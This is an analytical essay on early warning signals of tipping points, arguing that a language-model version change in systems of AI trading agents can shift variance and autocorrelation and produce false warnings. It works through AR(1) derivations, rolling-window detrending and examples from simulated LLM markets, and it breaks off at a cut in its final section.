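# Telling a model update apart from an approaching tipping point in systems of AI agents

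## What rising variance and autocorrelation are taken to show

Early warning signals are statistical measures of a system's fluctuations, used to judge whether the system is losing its ability to recover from small disturbances. Ecologists and climate scientists developed them to anticipate tipping points. A tipping point, or bifurcation in mathematics, is a parameter value at which a system's stable state disappears or becomes unstable. For example, a lake that takes in more and more phosphorus can reach one and turn from clear to murky. The slowly changing condition that brings the system to that point, here the phosphorus, is called the control parameter. The two most widely used measures are the variance of the observations and their lag-1 autocorrelation, which is the correlation between one observation and the next.

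Systems of AI agents (programs in which a language model decides what to do and then does it) also fluctuate, and an analyst can compute their variance and autocorrelation. Researchers have hardly tried this yet. The theory and nearly all of the testing come from ecology and climate science.

Suppose that most traders in a market are AI agents running on one provider's model, and the provider replaces the model. In the following weeks, the price's typical swing away from the asset's value is about a third larger than before, and a swing that would have lost half its size in two trading periods now takes more than four. In statistical terms, variance and autocorrelation have both risen. An ecologist who saw this in a fish population would suspect an approaching tipping point, but here the cause may also be that the new model trades differently. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*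 (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market with language models as traders. The price moved with the net orders, and the models differed in how much they bought or sold for a given gap between price and value, so a new model can by itself change how quickly the price returns to the asset's value.

### The model behind the two indicators

The usual starting point is the first-order autoregressive model, AR(1) for short:

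x(t+1) = μ + φ(x(t) − μ) + e(t)

Here x(t) is the state of the system at time t, such as the price, and μ is the level to which it returns. At each time step, e(t) is a new random disturbance with mean zero, independent of everything before it. Its variance, s², is the innovation variance. The coefficient φ lies between 0 and 1 and is the share of a disturbance left after one time step. If φ = 0.70 and a shock pushes the price 10 dollars above μ, the price will on average be 7 dollars above μ one step later, then 4.90, then 3.43.

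The variance of x follows in a few lines. Write y(t) for the deviation x(t) − μ, so that y(t+1) = φy(t) + e(t). The new disturbance is independent of the old deviation, so their variances add:

Var(y(t+1)) = φ² Var(y(t)) + s²

If φ and s² stay the same for long enough, the variance settles at some constant V, and V has to satisfy V = φ²V + s². Solving for V gives

Var(x) = s² / (1 − φ²)

The autocorrelation follows from the same equation. Multiplying both sides of y(t+1) = φy(t) + e(t) by y(t) and averaging gives a covariance of φV between neighbouring observations, because the disturbance term averages to zero. Dividing by the variance V leaves φ. So φ is both the share of a disturbance that remains after one step and the lag-1 autocorrelation an analyst would measure in a long record.

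As φ approaches 1, both indicators rise, and the variance grows without limit. If s² is 1, the variance is 1/(1 − 0.49) = 1.96 at φ = 0.70 and 1/(1 − 0.7225) = 3.60 at φ = 0.85. Between these two values of φ, the standard deviation grows by 36 percent, and the time a disturbance takes to lose half its size rises from 1.9 steps to 4.3. These are the figures for the imaginary market above. At φ = 0.95, the variance would be 10.3.

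However, the variance also depends on s². If φ stays at 0.70 and s² rises by 84 percent, the variance again reaches 3.60, even though the system recovers as fast as before. The autocorrelation does not depend on s², which is one reason analysts look for a rise in both.

### Why the return weakens near a tipping point

The rate at which a system returns to its stable state connects φ with tipping points. If an undisturbed system changes at the rate dx/dt = f(x), a small deviation y from a stable state follows dy/dt = λy, where λ is the slope of f at that state and is negative. The deviation shrinks as e^(λt), so an observer who samples the system at intervals of Δt finds that a share φ = e^(λΔt) survives from one observation to the next. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) spells out this step. As λ rises from strongly negative values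 toward zero, φ rises from near 0 toward 1.

Most of the literature focuses on one kind of tipping point, the fold bifurcation, at which a stable state and an unstable one meet and both vanish. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) starts from its simplest form, dx/dt = u + x², where u is the control parameter. While u is negative, the stable state is at x = −√(−u), and the slope of u + x² there is λ = −2√(−u). As u rises to zero, λ also goes to zero, and the pull back toward the stable state weakens until it is gone, which is called critical slowing down. Close to the fold, the variance grows as the inverse square root of the remaining distance in u, so it doubles each time that distance shrinks to a quarter.

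*Prospects for Acoustically Monitoring Ecosystem Tipping Points* (Le Penru, Bury and colleagues, 2025) explains the same thing with a ball in a cup. As λ approaches zero, the walls of the cup flatten. The ball rolls back more slowly after each knock and wanders further from the bottom, and an ordinary knock may carry it over the rim. Resilience here means how fast the system returns, though the word can also mean how large a knock the system can survive.

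If φ rises from 0.70 to 0.85 at a fixed sampling interval, λ has shrunk to 46 percent of its former size. In the fold model, this happens when u has covered about 79 percent of the distance to the bifurcation that remained when φ was 0.70. The market's new readings would therefore be serious if they really came from an approach to a fold.

A single value of φ does not show that a tipping point is near, because some systems recover slowly even when they are far from any threshold. Measurement error also lowers the observed autocorrelation. Scheffer and colleagues therefore advise interpreting the indicators in relative terms, and in practice analysts look for a trend.

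### How analysts look for the trend

Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, set out the procedure that is still common. They tested it on simulated data from a harvested resource, where they could be certain that a fold was coming. Harvesting pressure rose steadily over 1,000 time steps, and the stock collapsed at about step 970. They kept only the data from before the collapse. The observations need to be evenly spaced, and the interval has to be shorter than the system's recovery time, or the recovery will not show up in the record. Filling gaps by interpolation can create correlations that the system never had.

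The analysis itself begins when the analyst detrends the series by fitting a smooth curve to it and subtracting that curve, then works with what remains. Dakos and colleagues used Gaussian smoothing, a moving average that gives nearby observations more weight than distant ones, with a bandwidth of 10 percent of the series. If the bandwidth is too narrow, the curve follows the data so closely that subtracting it removes the slow fluctuations that contain the signal, while too wide a bandwidth leaves some of the trend in the data.

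The analyst then computes the variance and lag-1 autocorrelation inside a rolling window, a fixed-length stretch of data ending at the current observation. The window moves forward one observation at a time until it reaches the end of the series. In the harvesting example it held 485 points, half the series, which is also the most common choice according to *Multivariate resilience indicators to anticipate vector-borne disease outbreaks*, a study of West Nile virus. Short windows react quickly but give noisy estimates. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) puts the minimum at 30 to 50 observations.

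The result is a new series, one indicator value for each position of the window, and the remaining question is whether it rises. The customary measure is Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of values and asks whether the later one is larger. For n values,

τ = (pairs that rise − pairs that fall) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The variances 2.0, 2.3, 2.1 and 2.6 form six pairs, of which five rise and one falls, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. A series that always rises has τ = 1, one that always falls has τ = −1, and one without a trend should have τ near 0. Dakos and colleagues found τ = 0.944 for the autocorrelation of the harvested stock after detrending.

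Large values of τ arise by chance more often than one might expect. Two neighbouring windows of 485 points share 484 of them, so an indicator that happens to drift upwards tends to keep doing so for a while. Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2022), in *Practical guide to using Kendall's τ*, measured the effect on 400 simulated series from a harvested stock under constant pressure, where any trend was due to chance. Lengthening the window from 5 to 50 percent of the record raised the share of series that exceeded a particular value of τ from one in ten to four in ten. How unusual a value of τ is therefore depends on the window length, which the analyst chooses.

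Scarce data can instead hide an approaching collapse. When Chen and colleagues simulated stocks that were moving towards collapse and kept 200 observations or fewer of each, the values of τ scattered almost evenly around zero.

A τ therefore needs a significance test. Dakos and colleagues fitted a model with no trend to the detrended data, generated 1,000 artificial series from it, and checked how many had a τ at least as high as that of the real data. They also repeated the analysis over a range of windows and bandwidths. Chen and colleagues prefer a modified Mann–Kendall test, which corrects for the overlap between windows and needs no artificial series. In either test, a small p-value means that a process with constant properties would seldom have produced such a trend. It doesn't show why the properties changed, and replacing an AI model can change them, as can an approaching bifurcation.

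### Conditions that a new model version breaks

Inferring from rising variance and autocorrelation that a system lost resilience as it approached a tipping point relies on several assumptions that hold fairly well for a lake but may not for a population of agents.

Reading rising variance and autocorrelation as signs of an approaching tipping point assumes that the system stays close to a stable state while the control parameter changes slowly compared with the system's recovery. Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025) note in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points* that even climate researchers typically do not know these relative speeds. The speed of a version change is less uncertain, because if the provider switches all the agents at once, their behaviour changes between one time step and the next.

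The random disturbances should also keep the same statistical properties throughout. Boettner and Boers (2022), in *Critical slowing down in dynamical systems driven by nonstationary correlated noise*, point out that the common indicators rely on white noise, disturbances that are uncorrelated from one moment to the next. If the disturbances become correlated, the autocorrelation of the series can rise while λ stays the same, and if they become larger, the variance rises. Masuda obtained a large τ from pure noise of growing amplitude, with no bifurcation in the model. Agents on a new version may well make larger or longer-lasting errors than the old ones did.

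Finally, the method of measurement should stay the same. Rietkerk and colleagues describe an ocean data set whose compilers fill empty grid cells with a long-term average. Many cells are filled this way in the early decades and few in recent ones, so variance and autocorrelation can both increase towards the present for reasons unrelated to the ocean. Something similar could happen wherever an AI model helps to produce the record, for instance by scoring the tone of the agents' messages, because a new version of that model is in effect a new measuring instrument.

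### Missed transitions and false signs

*Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the published case studies and found that most early-warning indicators performed well in the majority of them. This result probably overstates how reliable the indicators are, since studies that look for a signal and find none are seldom published.

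Some transitions give little or no warning even under good conditions. In *No warning for slow transitions*, van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer (2021) simulated four systems with tipping points, including a harvested stock and a lake, and varied how fast each system responded. They applied the procedure above to 2,500 observations before each transition, so a perfect method would have given a warning every time. In the harvested stock, autocorrelation rose significantly in roughly 90 percent or more of the runs when the system responded fast, but in only about 40 percent when it responded at a fifth of that speed. They then kept the system fast and changed the control parameter more quickly. The share of runs with a significant trend fell from 100 percent at the slowest rate of change to 60 percent at eight times that rate. Part of this drop came from having fewer observations before the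 collapse, but the signal also weakened when they held the number of observations fixed.

Other transitions involve no slowing. A large shock can push a system out of a stable state, and a parameter can change too fast for the system to follow. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes report models in which both indicators fall before the transition because the cup gets narrower instead of flatter. An analyst who tests only for a rise would miss those transitions.

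Variance and autocorrelation can also rise where no transition is possible. In *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, Jäger and Füllsack (2019) added two kinds of random noise to twelve simple curves of growth and decay, such as a straight line, a parabola and a logistic curve, none of which has a tipping point. In rolling windows of 500 points, standard deviation and autocorrelation rose together in 11 of the 24 combinations of curve and noise that their tables list. The curves responsible get steeper over all or most of their length. A slope inside the window spreads the values out and makes neighbouring values resemble each other, and both effects grow as the slope steepens. The straight line, whose slope is constant, gave no joint rise.

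Jäger and Füllsack found the same pattern in the record of global surface temperature. Rescaling the artificial series did not remove the false signals, but each of the three detrending methods they tried removed all of them. The signal in the temperature record also vanished when they subtracted a moving average.

Subtracting the trend works because the problem came from the mean, and only the noise remains afterward. In half of the artificial series, the size of that noise still varied with the height of the curve, but variance and autocorrelation no longer rose together. A new model version can also shift the mean, but it can change φ or s² as well, and subtracting a curve does not remove those changes.

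## What a model update changes in a system of agents

A version change is any replacement or alteration of the model behind deployed agents. It affects the system by changing how the agents respond to what they observe. The market simulation by Ross and colleagues is simple enough that one can trace this effect from a single trader's orders to the φ of the whole price series.

### From the agents' orders to φ

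The simulated market has one asset, whose true value F the experimenters set. In each round, a language-model trader sees the current price, a short price history, its own cash and holdings, and a noisy signal of the value. It then buys, sells or holds. The other participants are noise traders, which buy and sell at random. After each round the price moves in proportion to the average net order, meaning purchases minus sales per trader:

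P(t) = P(t−1) + d × (average net order)

The factor d reflects market depth. In a deep market d is small, because the same orders move the price less.

Ross and colleagues split each order into a part that responds to the gap between value and price, and a remainder:

order = g × (F − P(t−1)) + r(t)

Here g is the agent's gap sensitivity, the slope of a regression of its orders on the gap. An agent with g = 1.5 buys 15 units on average when the price is 10 dollars below the value. The remainder r(t) contains everything else that influences the order, such as a reaction to a recent trend, and is uncorrelated with the gap by construction.

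Suppose that all traders have the same g, and write r̄(t) for the average of their remainders. Putting the orders into the price rule and subtracting F from both sides gives, for the deviation y = P − F,

y(t) = (1 − d·g) y(t−1) + d·r̄(t)

This is the AR(1) model again, with φ = 1 − d·g and random disturbance d·r̄(t). The agents close a share d·g of the gap in each round, so a new AI model with a different g changes φ from one round to the next while the asset and the trading rules stay the same.

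Ross and colleagues measured g for three models in markets where every trader ran the same one. Each run lasted 100 rounds, during which the value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The table also gives each model's tracking error, the average distance between price and value. The last two columns come from the formulas, with d = 0.2, chosen for illustration, and the same s² for all three models.

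| Model | Gap sensitivity g | Tracking error | φ at d = 0.2 | Variance (Gemini = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | 1.33 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 | 0.75 | 1.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 | 0.77 | 1.26 |

If all traders switched overnight from Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite to Claude Sonnet 4.6, φ would go from 0.70 to 0.77. By the variance formula, the price's variance would settle 26 percent higher, and a disturbance would take 2.7 rounds to shrink by half instead of 1.9. Both indicators would rise because of this single change and then stop rising.

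The size and direction of this effect depend on d. The same swap would raise the variance by up to 31 percent in a very deep market and by 15 percent at d = 0.5, but would lower it by 24 percent at d = 1. In such a thin market, the Gemini traders' orders push the price past the value in every round (φ is −0.51), and the more cautious Sonnet traders overshoot less (φ is −0.15). To predict the effect of the swap, an analyst therefore needs to know how strongly the price reacts to orders, as well as how aggressively the new model trades.

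The tracking errors suggest that a real swap would change more than g alone. Under the formulas, with equal noise, the typical distance between price and value would be at most 15 percent larger for Sonnet than for Gemini at any market depth, but the measured difference was 58 percent. Part of that difference may come from the rounds after the two jumps in value, when the price was still catching up, and part from noisier orders or limits on what the agents could buy. The ranking by g matches the ranking by tracking error, but three models is a small sample, and 26 percent is better read as an illustration than as a forecast.

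Ross and colleagues also describe conditions that make the AR(1) approximation less accurate. Jumps in the true value add temporary deviations to the ordinary fluctuations. If the remainders are positively correlated from one round to the next, the long-run variance is larger than the formula gives. Agents that run out of cash or stock can't trade in proportion to the gap, so their response is no longer linear.

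### From a swap between providers to an update

Replacing a Google model with an Anthropic one is only a stand-in for an update, since successive versions from one provider may be more alike than these two. Some evidence suggests that successive versions still differ in ways that matter. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) compared successive releases of Claude Opus and GPT within the same surrounding software and found that the structure of the agents' commands shifted between releases. That study concerned programming and did not measure anything like g.

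A closer case comes from Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, who placed 15 language models in a different simulated market. Six agents forecast the price for 50 periods, and the forecasts themselves determined it:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The true value is 60, because a forecast of 60 produces a price of 60. If the agents expect a share k of the latest deviation from 60 to persist, the new deviation is k/1.05 times the old one, so φ = k/1.05. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini forecast close to 60 throughout, which corresponds to a k near zero, and none of its six runs produced a bubble, defined as a price above 300 for at least three periods in a row. All six runs with o3-mini, an earlier OpenAI model, produced one. A deployer who switched from o3-mini to GPT-5 Mini would have ended up with a very different market without changing providers, and the opposite switch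 would have looked like the onset of an instability.

Parameters can also differ between models in systems without a price. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of 32 agents that exchanged messages about a yes-or-no question for eight rounds. They fitted an equation that predicts the probability of an agent holding a given opinion in the next round from its own leaning and its neighbours' opinions. On mathematics questions, the fitted weight of one friendly neighbour was 3.03 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.25 for Gemma-3n-E4B. These weights add to the logarithm of the odds, so one friendly neighbour who favoured an answer multiplied the agent's odds of choosing it by about 21 for GPT-4o-mini and 3.5 for Gemma.

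El and colleagues also estimated a critical temperature for the groups, the level of randomness above which firm shared opinions would no longer form. All the models they tested were below it. Weaker influence between neighbours has much the same effect as more randomness, so a change of model can move a group towards or away from this critical point while the network and the question stay the same.

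### Shared errors and the size of the noise

In Ross and colleagues' market, the random disturbance is d·r̄(t), so the innovation variance s² is d² times the variance of the average remainder. If each agent's remainder has variance σ² and the average correlation between two agents' remainders is ρ, then for N agents

Var(r̄) = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as the number of trading agents grows, because independent errors cancel out, but the second term stays the same.

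To estimate ρ, Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied in gap, price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. They averaged five answers per model and scenario, removed the part that the gap explained, and correlated what was left for each of the 21 pairs of models. The variance was 0.021 for a single model, and the term that does not shrink as agents are added was 0.010, which implies a ρ of about 0.48. For 100 agents with independent errors, the variance of the average would be 0.00021. With this correlation it is about 0.0101, or 48 times as large.

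More capable models acted more alike. A regression used each pair's average capability and whether both models came from the same provider to predict how alike they acted. It explained 48 percent of the variation between pairs when capability was measured by user ratings, and 58 percent when it was measured by scores on a knowledge and reasoning test. Sharing a provider made no significant difference. The 21 pairs are weaker evidence than 21 independent pairs would be, because each model appears in six of them and one unusual model could affect all six.

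*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) reduced this problem by studying 38 models and resampling whole models instead of pairs to estimate uncertainty. The study measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. The average was 0.167 in the most similar pairs and 0.086 even in the fifth of pairs whose writing differed most in its sequential patterns. The models were answering test questions, so the result supports the existence of shared errors but gives little indication of how large these would be in trading.

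If the agents in a market run on several models and more capable versions replace all of them, ρ may rise. If ρ rises from 0.3 to 0.5 in a large population while σ² stays the same, s² and the variance of the price both grow by 67 percent. φ does not change, because it depends only on d and g. The more capable models may also make smaller errors, which would lower σ² and could offset the rise in ρ.

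### Four kinds of step

A step is a change in a parameter that happens at one moment and persists. A version change can produce four kinds of step, which differ in how they affect the indicators once the system has settled again.

| Step in | What changes | Variance after settling | Lag-1 autocorrelation after settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | The value μ to which the system returns | Unchanged | Unchanged |
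| Noise | The innovation variance s² | Changes in proportion to s² | Unchanged |
| Recovery | The share φ of a disturbance that remains | Rises or falls with φ | Equals the new φ |
| Measurement | How the record relates to the system | Can change | Can change |

**A step in level** occurs if the new version values the asset more highly than the old one did. If its estimate is b dollars too high, it trades as if the asset were worth F + b, and the price settles there. Ross and colleagues produced a related effect by telling every agent, in commentary, that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high. When all traders were language models, the tracking error was five to seven times that of a market with only noise traders. A new version that relied more on such commentary than its predecessor would shift the price even if the commentary stayed the same.

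A model update can also change the level and the recovery together. If the agents always buy c units more than they would in response to the gap alone, the price settles c/g above the value. For c = 3, replacing Gemini with Sonnet would increase this difference from 2.0 to 2.6 dollars.

**A sudden increase in noise** can come from agents making larger errors or from their errors becoming more correlated. The system is pulled back to the value it fluctuates around as strongly as before, but the larger fluctuations can still carry it over a nearby threshold.

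A model update can cause a step in recovery by making agents trade less often, as well as by making them place smaller orders. If a new version of Gemini placed the same orders as before but sat out half the rounds at random, the average g would fall from 1.51 to about 0.76, and φ would rise from 0.70 to 0.85 at d = 0.2. A safety update that made agents decline more trades could have this effect, even though people would not describe it as a change in trading strategy. An update that made the agents more responsive would lower φ, as long as d·g stayed below 1. If d·g went above 2, each correction would overshoot by more than the last and the price would no longer settle.

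**A step in measurement** leaves the system as it was. In the earlier example of a language model that scores the tone of the agents' messages, suppose that each score contains an independent error with variance q. If the true series has variance V, the recorded variance is V + q and the recorded lag-1 autocorrelation is

φV / (V + q)

With φ = 0.70, V = 1.96 and q = 0.5, the recorded autocorrelation is 0.56. If a better scoring model reduces q to 0.1, the recorded autocorrelation rises to 0.67 and the recorded variance falls from 2.46 to 2.06. The higher autocorrelation looks like slower recovery, but it comes only from the better scoring. A scoring model that instead stretched all scores by 15 percent would raise the variance by 32 percent and leave the autocorrelation unchanged.

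One version change can cause several of these steps at once. When the same provider's model both runs the agents and scores their messages, even a measurement step can occur on the same day as a step in recovery.

### How many agents change, and how quickly

The price responds to average orders, so φ depends on the average g across all agents. If one deployer runs 5 percent of the traders and moves them from Gemini to Sonnet, the average g falls from 1.51 to 1.49. At d = 0.2, the variance rises by about 1 percent, which would be too small to distinguish from sampling error in almost any record. The deployer might therefore see a large change in behaviour in its own logs with no detectable change in the market's indicators.

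When a provider replaces the model behind all its customers' agents on one day, many deployers switch models at once without deciding to. Such a change could affect many accounts. The broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), which also notes that builders tend to copy a few published designs that share the same models. If every trader in the example used the updated model, the market would take the full step from φ = 0.70 to 0.77.

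Even when all agents change model at once, their behaviour may not change abruptly, because they can keep the history that the old model wrote. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had one model begin a series of related tasks, such as shopping for compatible products, and another finish it. They compared the second model's behaviour with its behaviour when it handled the whole series itself. When a larger Qwen model took over a smaller one's history, it mentioned budgets and checked its work less often than it did on its own, almost as rarely as the smaller model. Replacing the history with summaries reduced the effect.

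Nobody has measured whether g carries over in this way. If it did, and a Sonnet agent at first kept half the difference between the two models, its g would start at 1.33 instead of 1.15. Then φ would go to 0.73 at first and move towards 0.77 as newer entries replaced the old history. Choi and colleagues tested swaps between models of different sizes or from different developers, so inherited habits might be harder to notice after an ordinary update.

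In a staged rollout, the provider moves its customers over in groups, or deployers switch at times of their own choosing. Each agent still changes abruptly, but the average g moves gradually. If w is the share of traders that have switched from Gemini to Sonnet, then at d = 0.2

φ = 0.698 + 0.072w

| Share switched | φ | Variance compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.698 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.716 | 1.05 |
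| 50% | 0.734 | 1.11 |
| 75% | 0.752 | 1.18 |
| 100% | 0.770 | 1.26 |

If the rollout takes three months, φ really rises for three months. This is drift, a gradual change in a parameter, so indicators that show it are correct. Unlike a continuing approach to a tipping point, it is caused by the rollout and ends when the last agent has switched.

The formula assumes that an agent's behaviour does not depend on which other agents are trading, and experiments with mixed markets contradict this. Saxena and colleagues tested six models. In markets of a single model, two of them always formed bubbles and the other four never did. When all six traded together, bubbles formed in about half of 50 runs with identical settings. In another experiment, they put a single Gemini 3 Flash agent among five agents running Qwen3-14B, a model prone to bubbles. Gemini always forecast the true value in a market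 of only Gemini agents, but here it began to follow the trend and made the swings larger. A single GPT-5 Mini agent also began to follow the trend, but it made the swings smaller.

*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports a similar irregularity in markets with two kinds of model. In several mixtures, mispricing fell between the levels found in markets with only one of the models, but in others it was about as high as in a market with only the more bubble-prone model. A market halfway through a rollout may therefore behave much like one in which every agent still runs the less stable version, and most of the improvement from a steadier version could come only near the end of the rollout.

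### What it means to call an update exogenous

A change is exogenous if its cause lies outside the system's own dynamics. For example, a model release causes an exogenous change in a market if the provider fixed the release date months earlier. When a deployer replaces a model because it has been losing money in a turbulent market, the change is at most partly exogenous, because the turbulence helped cause it. A rise in variance before the switch may then be part of the reason for the switch.

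An exogenous update comes from outside the system but may still change its resilience. After the swap from Gemini to Sonnet, the agents close 23 percent of a gap per round instead of 30 percent. Five rounds after a 10-dollar shock, an average of 2.7 dollars of the gap remains, compared with 1.7 dollars before the swap. The market has lost resilience, even though the change came from a provider.

*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how strongly an outside change can affect a system that has a tipping point. It simulates a community of GPT-4o agents that work in factories, share or steal resources, and disappear if they cannot cover their daily consumption. The population tends towards a stable size, but tends to collapse if it falls below an unstable threshold. The experimenters left the environment unchanged and used prompts to remove one value, such as benevolence,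 from about half the agents. A deployer who edits the agents' instructions makes the same kind of change.

| Value removed | Distance from stable size to threshold (residents) | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| Benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 |
| Power | 11.2 | 0.989 |
| Tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 |

When autocorrelation is close to 1, small differences in it correspond to large differences in recovery. The share of a deviation that disappears each day, 1 − φ, falls from 1.5 to 0.7 percent without benevolence and rises to 4.2 percent without tradition. These absolute figures are doubtful because Zhang and colleagues pooled runs that began with 3 to 33 residents, and a slow movement away from the starting size also raises the autocorrelation. The comparison between conditions is more reliable, since all four used the same range of starting sizes, and their order by autocorrelation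 matches their order by distance to the threshold. All three changes were exogenous. Two brought the community closer to collapse, and removing tradition moved it further away.

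## How a single step produces a false warning

An analyst who computes an indicator in a rolling window treats all the data in the window as coming from one process. Le Penru and colleagues state that this requires the mean, variance and autocorrelation to stay roughly constant within each window. A version change breaks that condition in any window that includes data from both before and after it. The indicators then describe a mixture of two processes, and their behaviour depends on which parameter changed.

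### A jump in level

Suppose the price in the simulated market fluctuates around 100 dollars with a variance of 1 and φ = 0.3. An update then makes the agents value the asset 2 dollars more highly. The price rises by 1.40 dollars in the first round and by a total of 1.82 dollars after two, which is almost immediate compared with a window of several hundred rounds. It then fluctuates around 102 dollars just as it did around 100, so the market recovers from shocks as fast as before.

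Let D be the size of the jump, v the variance on either side of it, and p the share of the window that comes after it. The mean of the whole window lies pD above the old level. The old observations are therefore centred pD below the window's mean and the new ones (1 − p)D above it. Averaging the squares of these two displacements, weighted by their shares of the window, gives

(1 − p)(pD)² + p((1 − p)D)² = p(1 − p)D²

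and this adds to the ordinary variance:

variance in the window = v + p(1 − p)D²

The covariance between neighbours grows by almost the same amount. Only one pair of neighbours straddles the jump, and in every other pair both observations have the same displacement. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives

lag-1 autocorrelation ≈ (φv + p(1 − p)D²) / (v + p(1 − p)D²)

Casini, Deng and Perron (2021), in *Theory of Low Frequency Contamination from Nonstationarity and Misspecification*, derived the same extra term for a much wider class of processes.

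When the jump is in the middle of the window, p = 0.5 and the extra term is 0.25 × 4 = 1. The variance doubles from 1 to 2, and the measured autocorrelation rises from 0.3 to (0.3 + 1)/2 = 0.65. In the fold model, a real rise in φ from 0.3 to 0.65 would mean the control parameter had covered 87 percent of the remaining distance to the bifurcation. With the same jump, even a series of independent observations (φ = 0) would show an autocorrelation of 0.5.

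As the window moves on, p grows from 0 to 1 and both indicators trace a hump:

| Share of window after the jump | Variance | Autocorrelation, true φ = 0.3 | Autocorrelation, true φ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 1.36 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| 25% | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 90% | 1.36 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

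Autocorrelation rises fastest immediately after the update. When only a tenth of the window is post-update data, more than half of the rise has already happened.

Casini and colleagues also showed that the extra term is the same at every lag, so a jump makes even distant observations look related. Krämer and Tameze Azamo (2006), in *Structural Change and long memory in the GARCH(1,1)-model*, illustrated this with 4,000 observations of a process whose true autocorrelation is zero from the third lag on. The mean jumped from −d to d halfway through. By the formula above, the estimated autocorrelation at all of those lags should be about 0.40 for d = 1, 0.73 for d = 2 and 0.91 for d = 4. Their plotted estimates likewise rise towards 1 as d increases.

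Even a temporary jump can have this effect. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) describes simulated systems that collapsed by chance, although their recovery had not weakened. In some of them, the move away from the stable state took up much of the window, and variance and autocorrelation rose together.

### Why the hump passes a trend test

Kendall's τ depends only on which of two indicator values is larger, so the size of the jump hardly matters once it stands out from the sampling noise. The timing matters a great deal. Take a record of 1,000 observations and windows of 500, the customary half. Without sampling noise, both indicators would have these values of τ:

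| Update after observation | Course of the indicators | τ |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | Fall, then stay level | −0.75 |
| 500 | Rise, then fall back | 0.00 |
| 750 | Stay level, then rise | 0.75 |
| 900 | Stay level, then begin to rise | 0.36 |

The same harmless jump can look like an approaching tipping point, no change, or a gain in resilience. An analyst monitoring the system live will see the false warning first, because the indicators can only rise during the first half-window after the update. If the analyst tests only the windows since the update, τ will be close to 1 during that time.

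A significance test does little to prevent a false warning. In a window of 500 observations, the jump raises the variance by 1.0 and the autocorrelation by 0.35, while their standard errors are about 0.07 and 0.04. A test would correctly find the trend significant, even though the market recovers no more slowly than before.

### What smooth detrending leaves behind

The usual procedure subtracts a smooth curve from the data before computing anything, and in the tests by Jäger and Füllsack this removed every false signal. But their curves were all smooth, and a smooth curve cannot follow a jump. It starts to climb before the jump and is still climbing afterwards, so the data lie below the curve by up to D/2 just before the update and above it by up to D/2 just after. Subtracting the curve leaves a dip followed by a peak.

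If the Gaussian smoothing weights have a standard deviation of h observations and the window has length W, the leftover adds about 0.23 D²h/W to the variance once the window contains all of it. With h = 50, W = 500 and the 2-dollar jump, the variance rises from 1 to 1.09 and the autocorrelation from 0.30 to 0.36. (This ignores the small part of the ordinary fluctuations that the smoothing also removes.) Detrending has therefore removed about nine-tenths of the false rise in variance, and the rest is hard to distinguish from sampling error. But the leftover's contribution to the variance grows with the square of the jump, so a 4-dollar jump would raise the variance to 1.37 and the autocorrelation to 0.48.

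Detrending also changes the shape and timing of the false signal. The indicators show a low plateau instead of a hump, and it lasts until the dip and peak leave the window. The rise begins up to about 2h observations before the update, because in a finished record the curve just before the jump is fitted partly to data from after it. With h = 50, an analyst looking back might conclude that resilience started to fall 100 rounds before the new version arrived, and that the update could not be the cause.

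In live monitoring, there are no later data to pull the curve upwards. Ten rounds after the jump, detrending still leaves 84 percent of the jump in the latest point, compared with 42 percent at the same point in a finished record. The first readings after an update are therefore the most distorted, and they will change as the analyst refits the curve to new data.

A narrower bandwidth leaves less of the jump in the data, but it also removes more of any real signal. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions*, a study of market crashes, used a bandwidth of 25 and a window of 500. At those settings, a jump of two standard deviations would add less than 5 percent to the variance. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) recommends repeating the analysis with several detrending methods. This is sensible, but any method that fits a smooth curve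 will leave some of the jump in the data.

Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes also mention analysing the change from each observation to the next. A jump then affects only one or a few values and adds less than 0.01 to the variance in the example. But the variance of these differences is 2s²/(1 + φ), which falls as φ rises, so it no longer works as a warning. Their lag-1 autocorrelation, −(1 − φ)/2, still rises as recovery slows, but only half as fast as φ.

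### Steps in recovery and in noise

An update that changes φ or s² leaves the mean where it was, so there is no displacement to add. The variance in the window is then simply the average of the old and new variances, weighted by their shares:

variance in the window = (1 − p)v₁ + pv₂

The autocorrelation is an average of the old and new φ, weighted by each regime's share of the window's total variance.

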